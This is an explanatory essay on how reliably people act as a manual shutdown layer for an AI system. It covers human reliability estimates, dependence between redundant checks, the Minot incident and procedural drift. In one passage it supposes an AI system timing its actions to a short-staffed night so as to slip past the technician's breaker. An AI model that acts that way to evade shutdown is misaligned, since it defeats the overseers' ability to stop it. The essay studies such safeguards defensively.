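Telling people the purpose also has no effect if they don't take it in. *Significance of Task Significance in Online Marketplaces for Work* (Ren and Curley, 2022) reports two experiments, one in a laboratory and one online, in which some participants read what the task was for and who would benefit. Their work improved only if they could recall this afterwards, and most could not. Raising pay by 50% made no difference to quality. An earlier summary of the research, *The Significance of Task Significance in Online Marketplaces for Work* (Ren, 2017), describes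 the tasks as proofreading Wikipedia articles or digitised books. It makes the weaker claim that quality improved "especially" among those who remembered.

The experimenters could decide who was shown the statement but not who remembered it. People with better English were among those more likely to recall it, and they presumably proofread better too, so the result doesn't prove that remembering the purpose caused the better work. It does show how easily an explanation goes unread. If the technician's instruction sheet mentioned AI only in a line at the bottom, she might still be an unwitting link, even though her employer would have a record of telling her.

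*How (not) to motivate online workers*, by Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues, suggests that general encouragement is no substitute for knowing a task's purpose. In the first of two experiments, 2,700 people on Mechanical Turk typed out fragments of an old Latin text. Some of them first read a message that praised them or asked for at least 25 fragments. In the second experiment, the messages used the techniques of charismatic speakers. Some of the messages reduced the amount of work people did, and none changed its quality.

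### Noticing that something is wrong

None of these experimenters planted a fault to see if informed people were more likely to spot it. Lyons and Zhang came closest, since two of their six questions were whether the photograph was of poor quality and whether it showed grazing land at all. But the form prompted volunteers to look for those problems, and nobody will prompt the technician to consider whether the lamp is wrong.

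Oak Ridge is a better example. The workers there routinely handled the uranium solution without noticing anything odd, while Segrè saw the danger on a single walk through the plant. He knew what the work was for, which they didn't, but he also understood the physics. The army knew the uranium was for a bomb and still misjudged the danger, because it didn't know how water affects neutrons. Telling the workers only that they were helping to build a bomb would have done little for their safety.

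The computing group also became good at dealing with errors. Shortly before the first bomb test, they had about a month for a calculation that normally took longer. They used to go back and repeat the work when a machine made a mistake. Then they noticed that a wrong number on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, and spread slowly from there. So they ran a small deck of about ten cards around the error, which went through the machines faster than the full deck of about 50, and used it to correct the main calculation as it continued. Knowing about the war probably gave them a reason to look for such a trick, but a clever operator could have seen the pattern in the cards without knowing that the numbers described a bomb.

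So the technician may need to know more than that the breaker stops an AI system. If she also knew that a software fault could keep the lamp green, she might become suspicious on hearing the machines in that row running loudly at 02:00, when the log shows them switched off for the night. If she knew only the purpose, she might still trust the lamp. If she believed her cover story, she would probably assume the noise came from the pumps.

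### Rare actions with severe consequences

The technician's job is to act correctly once, after perhaps a thousand uneventful nights, and no experiment described here tests that. Clicking on cells and proofreading are repetitive tasks in which one mistake matters very little. Hand-washing can save a life, but staff have to do it many times a day and seldom learn which missed wash harmed a patient.

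The results could underestimate the value of knowing the purpose, because that knowledge changes what a person thinks is at stake far more for a failed AI shutdown than for a picture of cells. They could also overestimate it, because the hand-washing experiments measured the signs' effect for only two weeks, and Grant and Hofmann warn that such effects are often short-lived. A technician who learned the purpose of the job three years ago may read a green lamp no more attentively than one who never learned it.

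An experiment to settle this would have to be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that informed people fail on one demand in 100 and uninformed people on two. A researcher would need about 2,300 people in each group, each facing one demand after a long uneventful stretch, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Chandler and Kapelner could afford 2,471 workers because they paid them $789 in total. Using the same number of night-shift technicians would mean paying each of them months of wages.

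## How often would an uninformed person get a routine safety step wrong?

Nobody has tested this experimentally, so any answer is an estimate. Engineers have made such estimates since the 1960s, in a field called human reliability analysis, because the designers of a nuclear plant cannot wait for enough accidents to count how often operators fail. One common method gives the night technician about a 0.6% chance of failing on a familiar demand if she knows what the breaker is for, and about 3% if she doesn't. If the first real demand is unfamiliar, the figures rise to about 5% and 26%. All four figures depend on judgements that another analyst could reasonably make differently.

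### From a task to a probability

An analyst first breaks the job into steps, such as walking to the panel, reading the lamp and opening the breaker. The analyst then chooses a base error rate for each step, which is how often people fail at that type of step under ordinary conditions, and raises it for error-producing conditions such as haste or poor checking. Finally, the analyst combines the error rates for the steps with each other and with the equipment's failure rates.

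A review for HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found 72 tools potentially relevant to estimating how often people make errors, and excluded 37 of them from further study. Four methods show the main differences.

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is arguably the oldest method of human reliability analysis. Alan Swain began publishing it in 1963, and the full handbook appeared in 1983. The analyst draws a tree in which every step branches into success and failure, looks up an error probability for each branch, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. The tree also includes chances to notice and correct an error, and THERP has equations for how one failure makes the next more likely. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) notes that analysts in many industries still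 use THERP's error probabilities, although it was written for the nuclear control rooms of its day.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), proposed by Jerry Williams in 1985, is quicker. The analyst picks one of nine general types of task, then consults a list of 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum effect. SPAR-H, which US nuclear regulators use, has only two base rates, 0.01 for working out what is happening and 0.001 for acting on it. The analyst adjusts them for eight factors, such as stress and available time. Favourable factors can lower the result, whereas HEART's conditions can only raise it.

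IDHEAS, a newer family of methods from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divides failures by the mental work involved: detecting a signal, understanding it, deciding, acting, and coordinating with others. It would separate a technician who overlooks the lamp from one who sees it but thinks it refers to the pumps. The NRC has also compiled tables of human-error data, including one that lists situations where a high percentage of people failed.

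HEART is the most convenient method for this question because its list of error-producing conditions includes misjudged risk and meaningless work, the two that most obviously distinguish an unwitting link from an informed one.

### The night technician's numbers

A HEART condition rarely applies in full, so the analyst estimates what proportion of its maximum effect is present, from 0 to 1. The rule for each condition is:

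factor = (maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1

A proportion of 0 gives a factor of 1, which changes nothing, and a proportion of 1 gives the maximum effect. The error probability is the base rate multiplied by all the factors.

*Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) applies the HEART tables to workers who cut the power to a line before maintenance. The base rate and maximum effects used here match those tables. For the technician, the nearest task type is shifting a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking. Its base rate is 0.003, or three failures in 1,000, with a range of 0.0008 to 0.007. The proportions below are assumptions for the example.

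| Condition | Maximum effect | Assumed proportion | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no independent checking | ×3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Mismatch between perceived and real risk | ×4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Little or no meaning in the task | ×1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Unfamiliar, infrequent but important situation | ×17 | 0.5 | 9.0 |

Weak checking raises the error probability whether or not the technician is informed. Her supervisor reads the log but never visits the panel at night, so weak checking is given a proportion of 0.5. An informed technician's error probability is therefore 0.003 × 2.0 = 0.006.

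The uninformed technician also misjudges the risk. This condition is weighted at 0.8 rather than 1.0 because she thinks the lamp protects something, and it multiplies her error probability by 3.4. The penalty for a task of little meaning multiplies it by another 1.4. Her error probability is therefore 0.006 × 3.4 × 1.4, or about 0.029. She would fail on about one demand in 35, compared with one in 167 for the informed technician.

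These figures apply when the demand feels routine to the technician. But she may never have seen an amber lamp, even if she has seen a green one a thousand times. Multiplying the figures by 9.0 for unfamiliarity gives error probabilities of 0.054 if she is informed and 0.26 if she is not.

This difference affects how often the whole safety chain fails. Suppose again that the software shutdown fails once in 100 demands, and that the manual branch fails only when the technician gets the step wrong. If the branches fail independently, both fail about once in 1,850 demands with an informed technician and about once in 390 with an uninformed one.

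### How far the numbers move

Changing one assumption at a time produces very different figures for the first unfamiliar demand.

| Assumption | Informed | Uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.054 | 0.26 |
| Unfamiliarity at 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.074 |
| Unfamiliarity at 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Misjudged risk at 0.2 instead of 0.8 | 0.054 | 0.12 |
| No penalty for lack of meaning | 0.054 | 0.18 |
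| Base rate of 0.0008 | 0.014 | 0.069 |
| Base rate of 0.007 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

The ratio between the two technicians' error probabilities varies less than the probabilities themselves. In the original calculation, the uninformed technician is 3.4 × 1.4 = 4.76 times as likely to fail, and factors that affect both people equally don't change this ratio. Even if both penalties applied in full, it would rise only to 5.6. It could be larger if the informed technician had also practised for an amber lamp. With unfamiliarity set at 0.2 for her alone, her error probability would be 0.025, about a tenth of her uninformed colleague's.

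The choice of task type matters at least as much as the proportions. Aghaei and colleagues treat checking that a power line is dead as a routine, highly practised task, with a base rate of 0.02. That task type would also fit reading a lamp quite well, and using it would raise the two figures for a familiar demand to 0.04 and 0.19. Another analyst might treat the lamp as an automatic system that correctly indicates what she should do. HEART's base rate for that task type is 0.00002, a thousand times lower.

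The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the job. If walking to the panel, reading the lamp and opening the breaker each count as a separate task with an error probability of 0.006, the informed technician's total is 1 − 0.994³, or about 0.018, three times the earlier figure.

The calculation left out a relevant condition. HEART allows a multiplier of up to 8 for a mismatch between an operator's model of the world and the one a designer imagined, which describes the technician and her cooling alarm very well. At a proportion of 0.8, the multiplier is 6.6. Replacing misjudged risk with this condition would give the uninformed technician an error probability of 0.055 on a familiar demand and 0.50 on an unfamiliar one. Including both conditions would give 1.7 on the unfamiliar demand, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

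The calculation gives an impossible probability of 1.7 because HEART treats the conditions as independent. These two are largely the same fact about her, since her wrong idea of what the lamp is for is why she misjudges the risk. SPAR-H has a correction that keeps such products below 1 and would reduce the 1.7 to about 0.63. That result would still count largely the same fact twice, so an analyst should choose one of the two conditions.

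Aghaei and colleagues were mainly concerned with who sets the proportions. They imagine asking two experts how far overload affects a worker who applies for a permit. One has a doctorate in electrical engineering and 14 years as a consultant, and the other has a master's degree in safety engineering and six years as an auditor. HEART has no rule for combining their answers, so the researchers propose recording how confident each expert is and weighting the answers accordingly. This uses more of the experts' knowledge, though a confident expert can still be wrong.

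### Where the multipliers come from

Williams later checked his own list against 30 years of research. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, describe a search through some 25,000 papers and other sources for experiments that varied one of the conditions and counted errors. They required at least ten participants per condition, and only 180 papers met their criteria. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, including all four in the technician's calculation, in each case either because new evidence supported the multiplier or because they found nothing to challenge it.

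Meaningless work is in the second group. Bell and Williams say the field lacks the data to know how much it affects reliability. In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, withholding the reason for a task barely affected accuracy, so a proportion of 1.0 is probably too high for the technician. Without the penalty for meaningless work, her error probability on a familiar demand falls from 0.029 to 0.020, and she is 3.4 times as likely to fail as an informed technician.

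So nearly all the difference depends on the ×4 multiplier for misjudged risk. The experiments about purpose described earlier don't test that multiplier, because none of them gave people a false belief about a serious danger.

Bell and Williams also added two conditions. Distraction can multiply errors by up to four, and the time of day by up to 2.4, with people most reliable at around 16:00 and least reliable at around 03:00. The technician reads her panel at 02:00. Applying the full time-of-day multiplier would raise the figures for an unfamiliar demand to 0.13 and 0.62. Moving the round to the afternoon might therefore reduce an uninformed technician's errors by a factor about half as large as telling her the truth would, and it would help an informed technician too. However, the move would be of little use if the AI system can fail to shut down at any hour.

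### Predictions against real operators

In the 1990s, the British researcher Barry Kirwan checked estimates from THERP, HEART and a third method against known error rates. He found HEART reasonably accurate, but not clearly better or worse than the other two.

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* was the first major comparison of analysts' predictions with the performance of control-room crews. In a full-scale nuclear simulator at Halden, Norway, 14 crews of licensed operators faced simulated accidents they had not seen in advance. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions, and the Halden staff assessed the crews without seeing those predictions.

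In one accident, a tube burst in a steam generator, where water from the reactor heats the water that drives the turbines. Each crew had to identify and isolate the damaged generator. When the radiation readings that would normally have shown which one it was also failed, 7 of the 14 crews did not do this.

In another, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to start emergency cooling before the generators boiled dry. Two of the three water-level readings were false. Seven of the ten crews whose results the researchers could analyse acted too late, though all seven started the cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. The trends on their screens could have alerted them, but they were absorbed in following the procedure for restoring the water.

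The analysts' predictions for the same action often differed widely. Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each action, they typically spanned about a factor of 10 for the lost water supply and 100 for the burst tube. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic. Many predictions understated the chance of failure at the hardest actions. One team, which had assumed that the crews would correctly diagnose the problem, estimated a 2.5% chance of failure at an action that every crew failed.

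HEART's predictions for the burst tube were among the best, but the team that used it could not repeat this for the lost water supply. The team had trouble finding task types that fitted, and repeatedly chose the one used here for the technician. The NRC also criticised HEART for having no reference points for the proportions, so the method gives an analyst no basis for choosing between 0.2 and 0.6.

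A second study had several teams use the same method to see how much the results depended on the analyst. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes how nine teams predicted the performance of four crews at a US plant. All four crews failed the hardest action, three failed the next hardest, and none failed either of two easier ones. The teams mostly ranked the actions correctly, and estimates from teams using the same method usually agreed to within about a factor of ten. Many teams again underestimated the difficulty of the hardest action. The teams also disagreed widely about the easiest action, which Liao and colleagues take as a sign that the field has no agreed base rate for errors under good conditions.

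An error of a factor of ten is larger than the estimated difference between the informed and uninformed technician. The comparison still has some value, because both estimates start from the same base rate and any error in it cancels out of the ratio. But the estimate that the technician will fail on 3% of demands is too uncertain to promise to a regulator.

The simulator could not have distinguished between the two technicians either. When none of 14 crews at Halden failed an action, the true failure rate could still have been anywhere from 0.01% to 13%. The estimates for a familiar demand, 0.6% and 3%, both fall well inside that range. If HEART's figures are right, testing the difference directly would take about 520 people in each group.

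A more serious problem is that every operator in these studies was an informed link. They were licensed, had trained for accidents, and knew what a reactor could do. The studies therefore test how well analysts can predict mistakes by people who understand the hazard, and provide no evidence on how many more mistakes people make when they don't understand it.

The Halden crews did worst when instruments misled them, even with years of training. If a fault made the technician's lamp flicker between green and amber, HEART's estimate for following a clear procedure would no longer apply, and 26% could be far too low.

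### What the calculation leaves out

Human reliability analysis mostly estimates unintended errors. HEART includes a condition for an incentive to use more dangerous procedures, but its maximum effect is to double the error rate, and doubling a small rate is a poor way to represent a habit. Suppose the technician skips the 02:00 reading one night in ten and fills in the log anyway. She will miss every demand that falls on those nights. If her error probability on the other nights is 0.029, her overall chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.029, or about 13%, and unintended errors account for only about a fifth of that.

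The calculation also applies to only one moment. An informed technician may have an accurate sense of the danger in her first week, so the condition for misjudged risk doesn't apply to her. After several quiet years, that condition's proportion might have risen to 0.5. The resulting factor of 2.5 would raise her error probability on a familiar demand from 0.006 to 0.015, about half that of a colleague who never knew. An analyst can enter the new proportion once it has changed, but can't use HEART to predict how fast it will change.

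An average error probability can understate the risk from an opponent who chooses when to act, because the technician may be much more likely to fail on some nights than on others. Suppose the uninformed technician fails on 1% of demands on nine nights out of ten, but on 20% on the remaining night, when the site is short-staffed and she is covering two buildings. Her average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, the same as in the main calculation. The average is the right number for equipment that breaks down at random, but an AI system or a saboteur with access to the staff rota could wait for a short-staffed night, when her failure rate is about seven times her average. The failure rate on the worst night the opponent can identify is therefore more useful than the average for assessing a safeguard against an intelligent opponent.

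Analysts use ATHEANA, which NRC staff developed, to search for situations that depart from the expected accident and make an error likely, whereas most methods concentrate on the expected case, as Dawson (2007) points out. An analyst could use it to ask what combination of staffing, noise and misleading signals would leave the breaker closed. Its probabilities still come from expert judgement, as the NRC explains, so the list of dangerous situations would probably be more useful than the numbers.

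### People who oversee AI

Researchers have begun to ask whether these methods work for people whose job involves an AI system. The framework by Gaube and colleagues treats human oversight as one safety layer in a larger risk management system. At its middle level of difficulty, error detection, the overseer notices inadequate behaviour by the AI and decides whether to override it. A nuclear engineer would want an error probability for this kind of action.

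Skogstad and colleagues see three obstacles to estimating this error rate. First, the standard methods have no task types or conditions designed for AI, and analysts cannot fully understand how a large AI system will affect the person using it. Second, the person's role may change gradually, as growing trust in the system makes them slower to intervene. Third, AI can have indirect effects, such as skills that need constant updating or a profession that loses status. An AI system that keeps learning adds to all three obstacles, because it can soon make a completed analysis out of date.

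A nuclear-safety reference, *Human Reliability Analysis*, also concludes that SPAR-H, ATHEANA and IDHEAS need extending before anyone applies them to operators who work with AI. It says new AI-related factors would be easy to add to SPAR-H, but describes IDHEAS as a better starting point because it already covers teamwork, which could include working with a machine. Much of the other recent work uses AI to study people. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that detect fatigue or overload in operators as they work. It finds that the field still has too little good data and depends on expert judgement.

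The technician is easier to analyse than these overseers in one respect, because she never talks to the AI system, takes its advice or learns to trust it. Her lamp and breaker would also have been familiar to Swain in 1963. But Skogstad and colleagues warn that analysts can easily be too optimistic about people who hardly ever act and must suddenly take control. Quoting 3% for the technician would be too optimistic in this way, because her first amber lamp may come after three years of green ones.

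## Are several uninformed people safer than one?

Several uninformed people are usually safer than one, but by much less than multiplying their error rates suggests. Suppose a second technician walks the same round ten minutes after the first, reads the same lamp and works from the same instruction sheet. Each fails on 3% of demands, which is roughly the single-person estimate for a familiar demand. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.03 × 0.03 of demands, or about one in 1,100. The real rate is probably higher, because whatever misled the first technician could easily mislead the second.

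*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), the draft handbook for THERP, illustrates the problem with two valves. An operator has to reopen both after maintenance, though the system will work if either one is open. He forgets a valve of this type one time in 100, so if the two errors were independent, he would forget both one time in 10,000. But the valves are next to each other, and in the example an operator who forgets one is certain to forget the other. He therefore forgets both one time in 100, and the second valve adds no protection against this mistake.

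### THERP's five levels

Dependence is how much one person's failure raises the chance that a second person fails. THERP divides it into five levels, each with an equation for the chance that the second person fails once the first has. In the table, N is the second person's own error rate, and the last three columns use N = 0.03 for both technicians.

| Dependence | Chance that the second fails | With N = 0.03 | Both fail | One demand in |
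|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 1,100 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.079 | 0.0024 | 425 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 200 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.52 | 0.015 | 65 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 33 |

All five equations have the form a + (1 − a)N, where a is the share of cases in which the first failure makes the second certain. In the rest, the second person fails at her usual rate, N. The value of a is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high.

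At high dependence, adding a second uninformed technician only about halves the failure rate. Telling the first one the truth might reduce it more, since HEART's estimate for a single informed technician was 0.006. Two uninformed technicians fail less often than that only if the dependence weight is below about 18%, slightly above THERP's moderate level. Two informed technicians with moderate dependence would both fail on about 0.0009 of demands. Two uninformed ones could match that rate only if they were completely independent.

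According to *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026), the equations match numbers 10-14 to 10-18 in the final 1983 handbook. Swain and Guttmann chose the weights without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them once there were data, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure the weights. They had students start up a simulated reactor and looked at how often a student who failed one action also failed a later one. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated weights ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures. No pair without a double failure is included, which probably makes dependence look stronger than it is. The same student also performed both actions in each pair, so the results are weak evidence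 about two technicians.

### A shared cover story

An analyst using THERP chooses a level of dependence based on how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. NRC likewise describes existing models as based on what two failures have in common, such as personnel or location. Two technicians who both think the lamp is a cooling alarm will tend to misread it on the same nights, even though they might seem independent by these criteria because they work in separate buildings and have never met.

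Suppose, with invented numbers, that on 2% of demands the lamp turns amber shortly after someone has serviced the pumps. Anyone who believes the cover story blames the servicing and leaves the breaker closed. On the other 98% of demands, each technician independently fails 1% of the time. Each technician therefore fails on about 3% of all demands (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01), as before, and both fail on about 2% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01²).

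This corresponds to a weight of about 66%, well above THERP's high level, even though neither technician has influenced the other. Adding eight more people with the same belief would barely help, because all ten would still leave the breaker closed on the 2% of demands that follow servicing. Someone who knew what the lamp meant would have no reason to connect it with the pumps.

### Six nuclear warheads at Minot

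In August 2007, a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly took six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads out of storage, and a B-52 bomber flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Air Force was moving missiles between the bases after removing their warheads. The bomber carried twelve missiles, six on a pylon under each wing. In the Air Force's official inquiry, *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, Raaberg traces the mistake to a change of plan. Staff had replaced one pylon with another and prepared the replacement, but the slides they used as a working schedule still listed the original pylon, whose missiles still had their warheads.

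The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) names four groups that should have checked what was in the missiles before take-off: the crew that opened the storage shelter, the crew that towed the pylons, the crew chief at the aircraft, and the aircrew. To check a missile in the shelter, a person had to shine a torch through a small window and read a label. If each group independently missed 3% of errors, all four would miss about one error in 1.2 million.

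None of them checked the armed pylon properly:

- The shelter crew should have needed about 45 minutes to check the missiles, but the armed pylon left after 22. One member said that he had asked whether it was "good to go" and a colleague had said yes. Another, whom he claimed to have assigned to the check, denied ever getting the job.
- Neither tow driver did the required check. The one who towed the unarmed pylon said he was "under the impression that this package for sure was Tac Ferry", meaning that it was ready for transport. He was right about his own pylon, which had paper signs saying so. The armed pylon had no signs, and nobody asked why.
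- The crew chief took over the missiles and passed them to the aircrew without the required verification. The team that attached the pylons to the bomber confirmed that the missiles were in a safe state, but its manuals didn't require it to identify the payloads.
- The bomber's radar navigator looked at one missile, on the unarmed pylon, and said that crews were trained to do only a spot check. People in the same operations group told Raaberg that they were just ferrying "carcasses".

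A controller could also have caught the mistake by looking up the pylons in a tracking program, which listed the warheads. He let both pylons leave without looking them up, and said nobody had trained him to check.

One person did object. The chief of the bay that prepared missiles for these flights told a supervisor by telephone that the pylon had never been through her shop. The supervisor checked a schedule and didn't find the pylon there, but the leader of the towing team told him it was the wrong schedule. Another schedule and a whiteboard both listed the pylon, so he let the move go ahead and never called her back. But the whiteboard was based on notes from a meeting that had used the faulty slides, so what he took for independent confirmation repeated the same mistake.

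The missiles sat unnoticed at Barksdale for nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The crew that came to collect them followed the procedure and discovered the warheads. They presumably expected unarmed missiles too, so a false belief did not make failure inevitable. Their check worked because they looked at the missiles instead of relying on what they had heard.

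Minot is good evidence that one false belief can defeat several checks, but weaker evidence about unwitting links. The staff there knew they were working with dangerous nuclear weapons and were wrong about one load, whereas the night technician is wrong about the purpose of her job. There were also other causes. The Defense Science Board found that some crews did not think "verify" meant physically looking at a missile, and the Pentagon's later Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management described a serious erosion of expertise and discipline across the Air Force's nuclear work. Poor training and discipline can also make several people fail together, so the shared belief may explain only part of the failure.

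### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals provide more systematic evidence, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses followed this rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Most were "primed", meaning the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse's check. Primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. At the panel, the first technician might prime the second by saying, "It's only the pumps again."

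Staff may also treat the second check as a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found the check "performative at best". Nurses were short of time and thought that checking a familiar medicine again was unnecessary. One said of a dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In a simulation in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of seven double-check items. The most common was the dosage, which 48% checked.

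Some evidence suggests that double-checking helps. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that it reduced the risk of a missed dose by 30%, with 11 missed doses among 260 double-checked prescriptions. This is encouraging for the technician's case, since a missed dose and a breaker left closed are both omissions. But the same article cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking prevents more errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review hadn't established whether the checks were independent, so they may mainly have tested primed checks.

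Nurses' checks of medicines depend heavily on each other's, even though nurses know why they are checking. So telling both technicians the truth would remove the shared cover story, but it would not stop the second from simply agreeing with the first.

### When another person makes things worse

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, calls them common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. In a common-mode error, one fault disables several safeguards at once. In social shirking, people make less effort because they expect someone else to do the job. In overcompensation, people take more risks because they feel better protected.

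If two technicians' failures were otherwise independent, shirking would have to raise each one's error rate from 3% to more than 17% before the pair did worse than one technician alone, because 0.17 × 0.17 is about 0.03. But at high dependence, a rise to 5.7% would be enough. A technician who knows that a colleague will read the lamp ten minutes later could plausibly become that much less careful. At Minot, Raaberg found that people throughout the munitions squadron assumed others were doing their jobs.

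The technician's employer would be more likely to overcompensate. A manager who multiplies the two technicians' error rates and gets one failure in 1,100 demands may postpone repairs to the shutdown software, although the pair's true failure rate could be one in 50.

The second technician could also undo a correct action. If she finds the breaker open and thinks her colleague overreacted to a cooling alarm, she may close it and restore power to the AI system. This couldn't happen if the first technician worked alone.

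Ghaffarzadegan built a computer model of a simple security system and added guards to it. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Such a model can show that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but not how often real guards behave as he describes.

### Making the checks independent

Sagan's argument doesn't rule out that truly independent checks improve safety. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before seeing anything the first nurse did. It cites guidance that two people working this way are unlikely to make the same mistake. The second technician could likewise record the lamp's colour and decide what to do before hearing from the first. This would reduce priming, but both technicians would still believe the lamp was about cooling.

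Giving them different explanations would help with that. Suppose the second technician thinks the lamp warns of an electrical overload, and that she wrongly dismisses it on a different 2% of demands, perhaps after electricians have been at work. If the other numbers stay the same, both technicians fail on about one in 2,000 demands, compared with one in 50 when they believed the same explanation. But two false explanations are harder to maintain than one, because the technicians could discover that something is wrong by comparing what they were told. Telling one of them the truth would also give them different beliefs, without a second cover story.

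Giving the technicians different explanations does not help if the lamp itself is faulty. If it stays green during a demand, both will walk past, so the second should have a separate signal, such as a meter showing whether the row is still drawing power. For nuclear weapons, Raaberg similarly recommended a radiation check on every missile leaving the storage area, which would not depend on what anyone believed was inside. Yang and Park's experiment slightly supports separating signals. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when two actions used different parts of the display. But it was about 28 points higher when they involved different kinds of mental work, so making two actions different does not always reduce dependence.

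Hiring the technicians through different employers would probably help least on its own. They would no longer share a supervisor, pick up each other's habits, or feel pressure to agree with a workmate. But if both employers wrote their instruction sheets from the same one-line work order, and both panels hung beside the pumps, the technicians could still reach the same wrong explanation.

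## How do unexplained safety procedures change over the years?

Unexplained safety procedures tend to change in small steps, each of which saves time or money and does no visible harm. Suppose the technician's manager loses two staff and moves her nightly round to every second night. A year later the site gets new pumps with their own temperature alarms, so he makes the round weekly. Both decisions are sensible if the lamp is a cooling alarm. But if the lamp can turn amber at any hour and stays amber until someone acts, the average wait for the technician has risen from 12 hours to 24 hours and then to three and a half days. The manager can't tell which changes could be fatal, because nobody has told him what the round is for.

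Safety researchers use the term "drift" for the slow movement of everyday practice away from the written procedure. Someone often then rewrites the procedure to match what people already do.

### Three accounts of drift

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, attributes the gradual shift towards unsafe work to everyday pressures. He compares people at work to the molecules of a gas, because they constantly try small variations in how they do things. Three boundaries limit these variations. The company fails financially beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Managers push staff away from financial failure, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures push the work towards the safety boundary, so the random variations add up to a steady movement in that direction.

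Backup safeguards make this movement harder to notice. When a plant has several, weakening one has no immediate effect, so nobody learns that the margin has shrunk. One person's distance from an accident also depends on what colleagues in other departments have done to the other safeguards. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to decay systematically wherever cost pressure dominates. The technician's breaker is one such backup, so a weekly round seems as safe as a nightly one as long as the software shutdown works.

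*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduced the drift in various scenarios. This shows that the pressures Rasmussen described could produce drift, but not how often they do so in real organisations.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after take-off in 1986. Fox's *Normalisation, drift and inversion* summarises her finding that deviance can become normal in an organisation without any formal decision to accept it. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* draws on her work to explain that this happens because each departure from the norm that seems to succeed becomes the starting point for the next.

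Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw assembly in its tail failed. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing this assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval grew to 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 it became eight months, or about 2,550 flight hours, with no limit on the hours themselves, although flying wears out the screw thread. Dekker stresses that each extension made sense to the people who agreed to it. But investigators also found no sign of adequate greasing at the previous service, so the longer interval may be only part of the explanation.

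Scott Snook, a US Army colonel, introduced the term "practical drift" for the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures", as quoted in ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*. He was explaining a 1994 incident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people (ISHN, *Catch the invisible drift*). According to Mutomorro's *Systems Thinking*, the fighter pilots, helicopter crews and air traffic controllers had each adapted their routines in small, sensible ways that were dangerous only in combination.

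An investigator at the data centre would look for different things under each of the three accounts. Under Rasmussen's, they would look at the staff cuts that led the manager to halve the number of rounds. Under Vaughan's, the first brief flicker of amber would matter, because if nobody acted and nothing happened, staff may have come to treat flickering as normal. Snook's fits a case where two groups each make a reasonable change. Suppose the technicians move the round to 06:00 because it suits their shift, while the AI company's engineers, who still think someone reads the panel at 02:00, set the lamp to reset itself at 05:00. A lamp that turned amber during the night would then reset before anyone saw it.

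### How the procedure changed at Tokaimura

The 1999 accident at Tokaimura, Japan, is an unusually well-documented case of people changing a safety procedure without knowing the reasons for it. The company JCO was preparing a uranium solution for Joyo, an experimental reactor, in a small building that it used for about two months a year. The uranium contained 18.8% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, compared with less than 5% in most of JCO's work. As at Oak Ridge, the water in the solution made a chain reaction easier to start.

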